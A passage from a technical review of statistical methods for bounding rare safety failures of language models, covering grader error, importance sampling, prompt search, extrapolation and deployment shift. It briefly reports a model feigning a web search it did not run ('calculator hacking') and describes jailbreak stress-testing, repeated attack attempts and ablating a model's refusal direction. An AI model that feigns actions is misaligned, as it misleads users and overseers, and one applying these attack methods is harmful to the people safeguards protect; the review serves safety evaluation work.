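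*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J², where J is the denominator, s + c − 1. A grader with J = 0.5 gives twice the standard error of a perfect grader. The paper also warns that using one set of error rates for two models can produce a false difference between them if one model's responses are harder to grade. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of correcting the count. For a limit of 1% and the grader above, the flagged rate has to be below 1.79%, although this threshold is itself an estimate.

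Most safety tests allow an easier correction, because failures are rare enough for people to read every flagged response and discard the false alarms. The developer then only has to correct for missed failures, by dividing the ordinary upper bound by *s*. If reviewers confirm three failures in 500 prompts and *s* = 0.8, the corrected upper bound is about 1.9%.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses automatic checks for some violations and a model for the rest. Because the model flags too much, the benchmark also reports a Rogan-Gladen correction, but only as a sensitivity analysis. That seems sensible when the error rates come from a small sample.

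### How reliable model graders are

Recent estimates of grader accuracy vary widely, partly because researchers measure it on different responses. Canesse and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open safety classifier, on 202 responses and found that it agreed with the majority vote of three people 92.6% of the time on whether the model had refused. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with thousands of human labels on responses to jailbreak attacks and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

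The second result probably understates how often the graders would be right on an ordinary test, because people labeled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. Labeling only flagged responses also means that the study can't show how many failures the flagging grader missed, which a developer with no recorded failures needs to know. The study's evidence on false alarms is more useful. Some attacks send up to 10,000 versions of a request and stop when a grader flags a reply, so they have many chances to find a grader's mistake instead of a harmful response.

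Accuracy in that study also varied with the attack, the tested model and the kind of harm. A developer therefore can't safely take *s* from a grader's published accuracy, or assume *s* is the same in all twelve categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) likewise notes that, on social media, error rates from a convenient validation sample will give the wrong correction if the grader does worse on the riskiest posts.

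Asking the same grader several times helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Combining different graders may not be enough either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. People need to label some responses in each category, including some that the grader judged harmless.

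## Estimating failures too rare for direct sampling

To show that a category's failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million prompts with no failures. Several recent methods need far fewer samples because they concentrate on the prompts or replies most likely to be failures and then correct for that bias. Most only estimate the failure rate, and the estimate can be much lower than the true rate.

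A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a given prompt causes it only occasionally. Sampling one reply per prompt can easily miss the second kind, as Broadwater's repeated sampling showed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Phi-4 always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.0% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, 27.1% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

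### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt by drawing replies from a second model that misbehaves more often. The evaluator first makes a less safe version of the tested model, draws *k* replies from it, and has a grader mark each one as harmful or harmless. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so multiplying these along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. The evaluator calculates this probability under the original model, p(x), and under the less safe version, q(x). Each harmful reply then counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one:

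estimated failure rate = (1/k) × [h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ) × p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)],

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. If the less safe version gives a certain harmful reply 2,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only three ways:

| Reply | Original model | Less safe version | Weight, p/q | Expected number in 500 samples |
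|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.98% | 50% | 2.0 | 250 |
| Harmful reply A | 0.015% | 30% | 0.0005 | 150 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.005% | 20% | 0.00025 | 100 |

With the expected numbers, the estimate is (150 × 0.0005 + 100 × 0.00025)/500 = 0.02%, which is the original model's true failure rate. The standard error is about 0.001%. Direct sampling would need about 2.1 million replies for the same precision, and 500 direct samples would contain no failures about 90% of the time.

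As long as the less safe version can produce every harmful reply that the original can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true rate over many evaluations. However, it is very sensitive to false alarms. If the grader wrongly marks one refusal as harmful, the error adds 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate, which is twenty times the true rate. A person should therefore check any harmful verdict with a large weight.

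### Checking the estimates against 10,000 direct samples

Angell and colleagues made their less safe versions by changing the models' internal activations. They compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and treated the difference as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction makes a model more compliant, but they removed only part of it because removing it all can make the replies so unlike the original's that the estimate becomes erratic. They also blended the modified model's next-word probabilities with the original's, and could switch back to the original model after the first few words. For each model, an automated search on 10% of the requests chose the best combination of these settings.

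They then drew 1,000 replies to each request from the less safe version and compared the resulting estimates with failure rates from 10,000 direct samples. The estimates closely matched those rates for most requests. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. In a second experiment, on flattery and made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where failures were rarest.

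This is good evidence that the method works for moderately rare failures, but the comparison is weak for rarer ones. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 direct samples produce one failure on average, and observing one failure gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.00025% to 0.056%. Angell and colleagues also excluded every request for which direct sampling found no failures, about 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, so the comparison can't show whether the method works on the rarest failures. One of the published estimates is 5 in a trillion, which no practical amount of direct sampling could confirm.

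A low failure rate for one prompt is also weak evidence about other wordings of the same request. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated failure rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern, with Llama-3.1-8B failing at least once in 100 replies on 11% of the original requests and on 61% of their worst rewordings.

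### How a missed route gives a small rate with a small error

Now suppose the original model in the three-reply example also gives a harmful reply C 0.1% of the time, with correspondingly fewer refusals. Perhaps C begins in an unusual format unrelated to the refusal direction, and the less safe version gives it only once in 100,000 replies. The true failure rate is now 0.12%.

In 99.5% of evaluations, the 500 samples don't include C. The evaluator then reports a failure rate of about 0.02% with a standard error of 0.001%, and the usual approximation gives a 95% upper bound of 0.022%, less than a fifth of the true rate. In the other 0.5% of evaluations, C appears with a weight of 100 and the estimate is about 20%. The method is unbiased because the rare overestimates balance the common underestimates. But when C is missing, the standard error doesn't reflect the omission, since it is calculated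 only from the replies that the less safe version happened to produce. A direct test with 500 samples could never give a 95% upper bound below 0.597%, which is much less precise but is above the true rate.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found a real example of such a route. They asked models for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no failures, so they searched the possible replies word by word. One strange opening, "IAA", had a low probability but was consistently among the ten most probable choices, and harmful text followed it. A less safe version of a model might produce this opening more often than the original, but this isn't guaranteed.

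The standard protection is a defensive mixture, in which a fixed share λ of the samples comes from the original model. The weights are then at most 1/λ, so a rare reply can't dominate the estimate. With half the samples from the original, C's weight falls from 100 to about 2, but the 500 samples still miss it in 78% of evaluations. Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models at each word. This keeps every reply possible but limits the weights much less. With equal blending over 20 words, a weight could in principle reach about a million.

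No correction can fully remove this problem, because only samples from the original model can reveal a route to failure that the less safe version never takes. With 250 such samples, a route that the original takes 1.2% of the time would go unseen in 5% of evaluations. Without further assumptions, a valid 95% upper bound therefore can't be lower than the bound from those 250 samples alone.

To do better, the evaluator has to justify a limit *W* on p(x)/q(x) for every possible harmful reply, including those that never appeared in the sample. The original model's failure rate is then at most *W* times that of the less safe version. In the first example, *W* is 0.0005. If 250 of the 500 replies are harmful, the less safe version's failure rate is at most 53.8% with 95% confidence, and the original's is at most 0.0005 × 53.8% = 0.027%. With reply C in the model, however, *W* is 100, and the same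 calculation gives a limit above 100%, which is useless.

### Searching for failure-prone prompts

Importance sampling can also favor certain prompts instead of certain replies. The evaluator then doesn't need the model's internal workings or word probabilities, because the weights depend only on how the evaluator chose the prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often three relatively small models get school math problems wrong. ("Five nines" means 99.999% reliability.) Each problem was a template with about 100,000 ways to fill in its names and numbers. The researchers began by sampling every value equally often. Over ten rounds, they raised the probability of values that appeared in wrongly answered problems, and then used a defensive mixture for the final estimate.

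The method works well when failures are concentrated in a few prompts. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from problems in which a certain fraction was 2/7. On another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting 35 × 43 wrong, and direct testing needed 156 times as many samples as the method for the same precision. Most of the other reductions were less than tenfold. The 156-fold reduction applied only when the model's answer was the majority vote of 16 attempts. With four attempts on the same template, more of the errors were random, so the method needed almost as many samples as direct testing.

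Kim and colleagues gave 99% confidence intervals based on the normal approximation. They repeated each evaluation 100 times and reported only settings in which 98% to 100% of the intervals contained a reference value computed from a billion resampled results. A developer testing a new model has no such reference value, so they can't filter out the settings in which the intervals are too narrow.

The search also can't improve until it finds a failure. For the model and template pairs with no errors, Kim and colleagues reported the exact upper limit for a million samples, 0.00053%. A developer who found no failures in a category could likewise report only an upper limit based on the number of samples. Kim and colleagues suggest extending the method to safety tests, but it isn't yet clear whether harmful replies are concentrated in a few prompts, as arithmetic errors are.

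### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting methods break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation, a splitting method, to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. They sent 1,000 random prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the 100 with the longest replies. They made small random changes to these to generate 900 new prompts, undoing any change that made the reply too short. They again kept the 100 with the longest replies and repeated the process.

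The first three stages each kept the top 10%, with thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens (words or parts of words). In the last stage, 33.5% of replies reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%.

Splitting used 3,700 evaluations and produced hundreds of such replies for the researchers to examine. The same number of direct samples would have contained about one.

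The estimate applies to a specific way of drawing prompts, which in this study was very artificial. Each prompt was a string of 40 tokens that the researchers generated from a random point in a space based on a small model's vocabulary. For one Nvidia model, switching from its own vocabulary to another model's lowered the estimated probability of extremely long output from 54.5% to 0.93%. In all four settings where Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling, the average of five runs was within the direct test's 95% interval. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

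Splitting for harmful replies would need a score that rises gradually as the model gets closer to failing, because a verdict of harmful or harmless provides no intermediate stages. Even with a good score, the method can miss a jailbreak that works only with an exact wording. If all similar wordings get firm refusals, the thresholds discard the prompts that small changes would have to pass through to reach it. The prompts in each later stage also descend from the same 100, so treating them as independent would make the estimate look too precise.

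Other methods apply similar ideas to the replies to a single prompt. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) allocates more samples to partial replies that seem more likely to lead to a failure, without retraining the model.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, started from a complete reply instead. They repeatedly cut it off at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favored high scores. They then reweighted the samples to recover the original probabilities. They tested the method on a tiny model trained on children's stories, with very hard-to-read text as the rare event. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could.

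The estimates were less stable for the rarest text. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some estimates changed by nearly their full size, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates. They computed their 96% intervals by resampling the runs, which can't account for kinds of reply that no run produced.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer can also measure each prompt's failure probability in a small test and forecast the highest probability in a larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make this forecast from the ten highest probabilities in the test. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives the forecast for the larger set.

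In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent of the highest failure probability by a constant. Suppose this probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the constant is 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a forecast of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts, and dividing once more gives 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for 100,000.

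The researchers tested this method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test that sampled replies repeatedly.

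The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method also underestimated the true value 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound should do so at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates and assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for billions of prompts would go far beyond their evidence.

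### Lower bounds on harm and on the time to failure

Nazeri and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, but it is a lower bound on the failure probability, and a safety claim needs an upper bound. Their search adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds to one prompt. The true failure probability for that prompt can't be lower than this sum, because any harmful replies the search missed can only add to it. The lower bound is certain if the grader is right. For the upper bound, they use the ordinary Clopper-Pearson method.

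The lower bound from a search can be far below the upper bound from direct sampling. For one question to Llama 3.2 3B, a search that generated only 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million, while direct sampling with the same budget gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The lower bound can prove that a model is over a limit on that prompt, but not that it is within one. Nazeri and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's word probabilities and internal activations.

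*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting how many replies a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. The researchers train a second model to make these predictions, then use separate calibration prompts to adjust them so that about 90% of new prompts should last at least as long as predicted. This adjustment is a form of conformal prediction, which gives guarantees even when the underlying predictions are poor. Many prompts produce no unsafe reply within the testing budget, so the method gives extra weight to the prompts the researchers could follow for long enough.

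The guarantee holds even if each reply depends on earlier ones, as in an adaptive attack, and requires only the model's outputs. But the promised share is slightly below 90%. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, it is at least

90% − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n],

where *n* is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight. With about 20,000 prompts, as in the researchers' main experiment, and the most favorable weight of 1, the guaranteed share is 86.8% at δ = 5%. Getting the allowance below one percentage point would take about 210,000 prompts, so this formula is poorly suited to limits on very low failure rates.

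In that experiment, a small Llama model completed sentences from a collection of nearly 100,000, and an automatic classifier judged whether each completion was toxic. The method came close to its 90% target at every budget tested. The guarantee holds on average over all prompts, but Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold within a subgroup. If prompts come equally from twelve hazard categories, the predictions could be wrong for every prompt in one category and still be right for 91.7% of prompts overall.

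### What a joint claim requires

These methods answer different questions, and most don't produce an upper bound on a category's failure rate:

| Method | Result | Source of randomness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe model (Angell and colleagues) | Estimate | Replies to one prompt | Model weights |
| Failure-prone prompts (Kim and colleagues) | Estimate with an approximate interval | Prompts from a template, and replies | Outputs |
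| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Estimate | Artificial prompts | Outputs |
| Rewritten endings (Dorman and colleagues) | Estimate with an approximate interval | Replies to one prompt | Outputs, and the ability to continue a partial reply |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Forecast | Prompts, using each one's failure probability | Word probabilities or many replies |
| Reply search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Certain lower bound on failure | Replies to one prompt | Word probabilities and activations |
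| Conformal prediction (Davidov and colleagues) | Valid lower bound on time to failure | Prompts and replies | Outputs |

A joint claim about hazard categories needs a bound that covers new prompts, which even very precise results for each tested prompt don't provide. Suppose the developer in the running example knew that the model would never fail on any of the 500 prompts tested in a clean category, however often it answered them. About 1.09% of the other prompts in that category could still always cause a failure, and a random sample of 500 would miss them all in 0.42% of evaluations. The simultaneous bound for twelve categories would therefore still be 1.09%. Lowering it would require more prompts or an assumption about the untested ones.

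Each category's bound also has to be valid at the stricter error level of 5%/K. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several alternatives to the normal approximation for calculating an upper bound from weighted samples. Hoeffding's inequality works for any sample size if the weights have a known maximum, but with twelve categories, 500 samples per category and weights of up to 2, it puts each upper bound about 15 percentage points above the estimate. Bernstein and betting-based bounds can be much tighter when the weighted results vary little.

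A stricter confidence level does not protect against a missed route. In the example with reply C, correcting for twelve categories raises the approximate upper bound only from 0.022% to 0.023%, still far below the true failure rate of 0.12%. If the developer uses the same less safe model in every category, one blind spot in that model could make all twelve bounds false.

Developers should choose the less safe model or the prompt-sampling scheme on one set of data and compute the bound on another, as they should when choosing among checkpoints. Repeated trials can reveal a method with poor coverage, but only if there are many of them. A method that is wrong 2% of the time, almost five times the allowed 0.42%, has about a 13% chance of making no errors in 100 trials.

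Planted failures would test for blind spots more directly. A developer could train copies of the model to fail rarely, each through a different route, and check whether evaluators who don't know the routes can find them. Finding all of 59 independently chosen routes would show with 95% confidence that the method detects at least 95% of routes of that kind. Natural failures may be harder to find than planted ones, so a published bound would still have to state the assumption that the method detects both equally well. Until developers can support that assumption, the joint claim should keep using the bounds from direct sampling, and the rare-event estimates are better used to decide where to test next.

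## Carrying test results over to deployment

A bound from direct sampling covers new prompts only if they come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Users write their own requests, so a developer who wants to say how often a released model will fail needs some reason to think that those requests are like the test prompts.

### Clean tests on unrepresentative prompts

Suppose 0.1% of the test prompts in a category are role-play requests, and the model fails on all of these and on nothing else. It gets through 500 prompts without a failure about 61% of the time, and the resulting upper bound of 0.60% on the failure rate is true for the test distribution. But if 20% of the harmful requests that users send are role-play, the model will fail on that 20%.

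Kaur points out that this gap has no limit. The requests that cause failures can be arbitrarily rare in the test and make up nearly all of the deployed traffic, so a clean test places no upper bound on the deployed failure rate without a linking assumption. One such assumption is that no kind of request is more than *W* times as common in deployment as in the test, and that the model fails equally often on each kind in both settings. Then

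deployed failure rate ≤ W × failure rate in the test.

With W = 5, the bound of 0.60% becomes 3.0%. In the role-play example, *W* is 200 and the bound is useless.

The two halves of this assumption can fail separately. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough to meet a precision target. When requests outside a system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the data to the new mix restored it to 93.5%, although the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct outcomes for the same inputs changed, only fresh labels helped. Reweighting couldn't, because the mix of inputs hadn't changed. A new system prompt or tool could cause the same problem for a language model by changing how it responds to requests the developer has already tested.

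Kaur also measured how much two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real user queries. One measure used shared words and the other used a neural network's representation of each sentence. Prompts within the same benchmark had similarities of 0.18 and 0.19 to one another on these measures, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the user queries. The two benchmarks were also about as dissimilar to each other as to the queries, so agreement between the benchmarks is weak evidence about deployment.

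Some separation between benchmarks and ordinary queries is inevitable, since most people aren't asking for anything harmful. Kaur warns that her sample covers ordinary use, and that a benchmark far from ordinary queries could still be close to real attacks. She knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle this. Similarity scores don't give a value for *W*, so they can cast doubt on a linking assumption but can't replace it.

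### Bounding risk under an explicit distribution

One response is to specify the distribution and limit the claim to it. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this for whole conversations in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* They took 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological harms or cybercrime, and generated 100 related but less harmful questions for each. They then fixed four rules for drawing a sequence of questions. One rule picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Another tends to move closer to the harmful goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

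Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each goal and rule, counted each conversation as one trial, and computed two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. For the safest models, the median upper limit on the failure rate was often 7.1% or 10.6%. These are the limits for zero and one failure in 50 trials, so a test of this size could not have shown that the failure rate was below 7.1%.

The choice of rule can change the result considerably. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median interval ran from 2.8% to 20.5% under the random rule and from 19.5% to 46.7% under the adaptive one. Both intervals are correct, but they don't describe the conversations that real attackers will have. Eshra and colleagues recommend treating probabilities under their artificial prompts as reference measures rather than estimates of how common a behavior is in deployment. That seems right for Wang and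 colleagues' intervals too. They are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but a developer would still need a linking assumption to turn them into a claim about users.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can sample real traffic instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. The developer takes a random sample of de-identified conversations with the earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader counts the failures, and the failure rate is the forecast for the new model. After release, the developer checks the forecast by applying the same grader to real traffic.

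The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Among categories of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual benchmark of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. Among the 11 categories with larger changes, the simulation did better in eight.

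Some of the forecasts were far too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. An ordinary confidence bound wouldn't have covered this error. With two failures in 100,000 simulated conversations, the 95% upper bound would be 6.3 per 100,000, less than a fifth of the real rate.

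Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest forecast errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because developers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. A published bound would still need an allowance for simulation error, based on how far off earlier forecasts were.

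Replaying traffic also reduces the chance that the model recognizes a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests. Outside auditors can replay public conversations instead of private ones. Estimates from 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

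The method leaves out some of the traffic that matters most for misuse, because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats and API requests. They also regenerated only one reply per conversation, so the simulated user never reacted to what the new model wrote. OpenAI describes the method as a complement to red-teaming and says that it can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

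### From failure rates to numbers of failures

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If users send a million harmful requests in one category, an upper bound of 0.6% permits an average of up to 6,000 failures. The simultaneous bound of 1.09% permits 10,900. If each of the twelve categories gets a million such requests and testing found no failures in any category, the bound on the total rate permits about 6,000 failures across all of them. To limit one category to an average of ten failures per million, the developer would need a bound of 0.001%, which requires about 300,000 test prompts with no failures.

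These figures apply to harmful requests, whereas simulated deployment gives rates for all traffic. Suppose a service handles a billion messages, of which one in 1,000, or a million, are harmful requests in the category. If the model fails on 6,000 of them, its failure rate is 0.6% of harmful requests but only six per million messages. A developer who quotes the smaller figure without its denominator makes the model look 1,000 times safer. Even a behavior at OpenAI's stated floor of one in 200,000 messages would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

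### Repeated attempts

An attacker who gets refused can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *B* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^B.

At p = 0.6%, the chance of at least one success is 45% after 100 attempts and 95% after 500. The second figure follows from the definition of the zero-failure bound, so a clean test of any size can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one success in the same number of further attempts.

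The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some requests are much harder to get answered than others. The three models below each fail on 1% of single attempts. The table gives the chance that an attacker who picks one request at random and keeps repeating it eventually succeeds.

| How failures are spread | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
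| Every request works 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| One request in 10 works 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The formula gives the value in the first row, which is the highest possible for a 1% average, so it is a safe upper limit for this attacker but may be far too high. An attacker who picks a new request each time has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts against each of the three models.

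Estimating *p* separately for each request creates the opposite error. Suppose a request works once in 1,000 attempts on average. It will probably have no successes in 100 attempts, so its estimated rate is zero and the formula predicts that it will never work. Its actual chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, correct this by assuming that the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The share of requests that have never worked then falls roughly in proportion to B^(−a), which is much slower than the exponential fall in the simple formula. If S_k is the share that worked within *k* attempts, the forecast for *B* attempts is

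1 − (1 − S_k) × (k/B)^a.

For example, if 60% of requests work within 100 attempts and a = 0.4, the forecast is that 84% will work within 1,000 attempts and 94% within 10,000.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that estimates each request separately. They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. One method was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th.

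This is good evidence about models that fail often, such as those tested here, where between 72% and 100% of the requests eventually worked. It doesn't carry over to a record with no failures, which contains no information about *a*. The fitted values also apply only to the chosen set of requests, as Feng and colleagues note.

A developer whose tests found no successful attacks can instead treat all the attempts on one request as a single trial. If 500 independently drawn requests each get 100 attempts and none works, the bound of 0.60% applies to the chance that a new request works within 100 attempts. This takes 50,000 replies but requires no assumption about how difficulty varies. The bound covers only attackers who make their attempts the same way the test did.

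### When an attacker keeps partial progress

Some harms require several successes in sequence. In the earlier example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an agent failed all ten attempts at each of four steps, or milestones. That record supported a 1% risk limit for far more attempts if a failure erased the agent's progress than if it didn't. Two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each had this record in a 2024 test.

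An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time, so at 97.5% confidence the record can't rule out such an agent. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has to pass four milestones in a row. A successful run could begin at any of the first B − 3 attempts, so the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is at most

(B − 3) × 0.088^4.

This stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185, probably because an agent can start a new run only after the previous one fails.

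If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. Its chance of finishing is 0.8% within ten attempts and 1.2% within 11, so the record supports the 1% limit for only ten attempts. Within 169 attempts, it would finish more than 99.9% of the time. The developer therefore has to know whether progress is kept before making any claim. An attacker who collects instructions one answer at a time is closer to the case where it is kept, because a refusal doesn't take away the earlier answers.

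Both limits assume that the agent's chance of passing each milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this. Evaluators start the agent from a state they prepared, which may be harder or easier to continue from than one the agent reached itself. The calculation also assumes that there is no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks.

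### Hazards missing from the category list

A joint claim about twelve categories doesn't cover a thirteenth. To estimate how much a test has missed, statisticians use a method that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing. If *n* is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample shows a new kind is

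f₁ / n.

Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, along with others that occurred repeatedly. The estimated chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is because if the developer picked one of the 1,000 sessions at random, the chance that it contained a kind of failure found in none of the other 999 would be exactly 1.2%, and the chance is almost the same for the next new session.

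The estimate needs a margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true chance. With 1,000 sessions and 95% confidence, that is 16 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 257,000 sessions. The stopping method of Li and colleagues needs fewer, but on their coding-agent records, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it still took about 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

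If the evaluator counts only failures and none has appeared, f₁ is zero. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate can still give an upper bound on the chance of a first error if the tester counts every kind of program behavior, including harmless ones. A first error would be a new behavior, so it can't be more likely than a new behavior of any kind. The rule of three is simpler for a language model. If *n* random sessions contain no failure of any kind, the 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate also covers unlisted hazards, provided the grader would have recognized them.

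All of these methods require independent samples from the traffic the model will face. Li and colleagues also allow sampling from a different distribution, but only if the developer knows how much more common each task is in deployment and can put a limit on that ratio. A curated prompt set meets neither condition. In the running example, every category appears 500 times and none appears exactly once, so the formula gives a zero chance that the next harmful request belongs to a thirteenth category. If the developer counted topics instead and had removed duplicates so that each appeared once, the formula would give 100%. Both numbers depend on how the developer built the set and can't be used to predict what users will ask.

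Replayed conversations come closer to the requirement, because the developer samples them at random from real use. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated traffic would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This finding covers one fairly common behavior and was made in retrospect. Past traffic also can't show how people will use abilities that the earlier model lacked.

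Even with suitable samples, the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides failures into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examined a related quantity, the share of situations for which a data set has too few examples. It divided motion-sensor recordings first by activity alone, then also by the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement. Under the finest division, about 95% of the probability belonged to situations with fewer than five examples. Similarly, an evaluator who treats all bad medical advice as one kind of failure will report a lower chance of new kinds than one who separates it by disease. The evaluator should therefore define the kinds of failure before looking at the results.

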